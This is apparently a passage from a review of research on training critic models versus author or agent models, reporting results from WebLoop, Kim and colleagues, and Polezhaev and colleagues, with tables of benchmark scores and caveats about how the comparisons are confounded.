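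The benefit of a trained critic also depended on the author model it was trained with. When Kim and colleagues used critiques to train Qwen3-8B, a critic trained with Qwen3-8B itself produced a gain of 3.63 points, while critics trained to help Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B produced gains of 2.29 and 2.75 points. An experiment that freezes the author therefore measures both how good the critic is in general and how well it suits that author.

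*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WebLoop, a method that trains one model to write, critique and revise web pages. A browser tests the pages, but the critic sees only the requirements and the code. Training follows the two-stage pattern of Critique-RL, rewarding the critic first for correctly identifying which requirements a page meets, then mainly for how much the revised pages improve. The trained versions below all started from Qwen3.5-9B and used the same data and the same budget for generating training attempts.

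| Training | WebRise, first page | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first page | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 32.8 | 23.5% | 31.1% |
| Writing only | 36.9 | not given | 23.0% | not given |
| Writing and revising, no critique | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6% | 26.7% |
| Writing first, then critique and revision | 35.2 | 40.1 | 26.3% | 36.1% |
| All three together | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2% | 38.9% |

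Including critique raised the final score by 1.5 points on WebRise and 12.2 on WebGen-Bench. But the comparison version had no critiques at all, so these gains combine the effect of having a critic with the effect of training one. Even the untrained model gained 7.6 points on WebGen-Bench from a round of its own critique and revision.

Most of WebLoop's gain appears in the first page, before any revision (8.9 of 11.3 points on WebRise and 10.7 of 15.4 on WebGen-Bench). Revision added 2.6 points on WebRise and 7.6 on WebGen-Bench before training, but 2.4 and 4.7 after it, perhaps because better first pages left fewer faults to fix. At 27 billion parameters, revision also added less on WebRise after training (2.0 points, down from 7.8), but it added more on WebGen-Bench (10.3, up from 8.3). All three roles share the same weights, so training any of them can improve the others, and no version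 trained the critic alone.

### The closest comparison

None of the studies here compares the two roles on equal terms. Polezhaev and colleagues come closest, because they also trained their Qwen3-4B agent directly on MuSiQue. These are the success rates with the supplied passages, on the same 200 questions with eight attempts at each:

| Agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Critic trained with the untrained agent | Critic trained with the trained agent |
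|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.6% | 23.3% | 46.9% | not given |
| Trained | 49.7% | not given | 51.7% | 63.6% |

Training the agent raised its success rate by 28.1 points, and adding the trained critic to the original agent raised it by 25.3. The resulting scores differ by 2.8 points, and each has a standard error of nearly 3, so neither approach is clearly better. The comparison is also uneven because the agent trained for 1,120 steps with eight attempts per question, while the critic trained for 2,000 steps with 16 pieces of advice at each point. The agent trained without advice, so its gain measures problem-solving rather than revision.

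The ranking reverses when the agent searches Wikipedia, where training the critic gives the higher score. The original agent scored 21.1% with a trained critic, and the trained agent scored 19.7% without one. But only the critic had trained on Wikipedia searches.

How much a critic adds also depends on which version of the agent it was trained with. The critic trained with the original agent added 25.3 points to that agent's score but only 2.0 to the trained agent's. A critic trained later, with the trained agent, added 13.9 points to that agent's score. A developer who tested only the first critic would conclude that the trained agent had little use for a critic.

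Even the timing of the advice can matter more than the difference between the roles. In a separate test with the supplied passages, Polezhaev and colleagues gave the original agent one piece of advice from a trained critic at a fixed step. The same agent with the same critic succeeded 17.8% of the time when the advice came at the third step and 30.9% when it came at the fourth.
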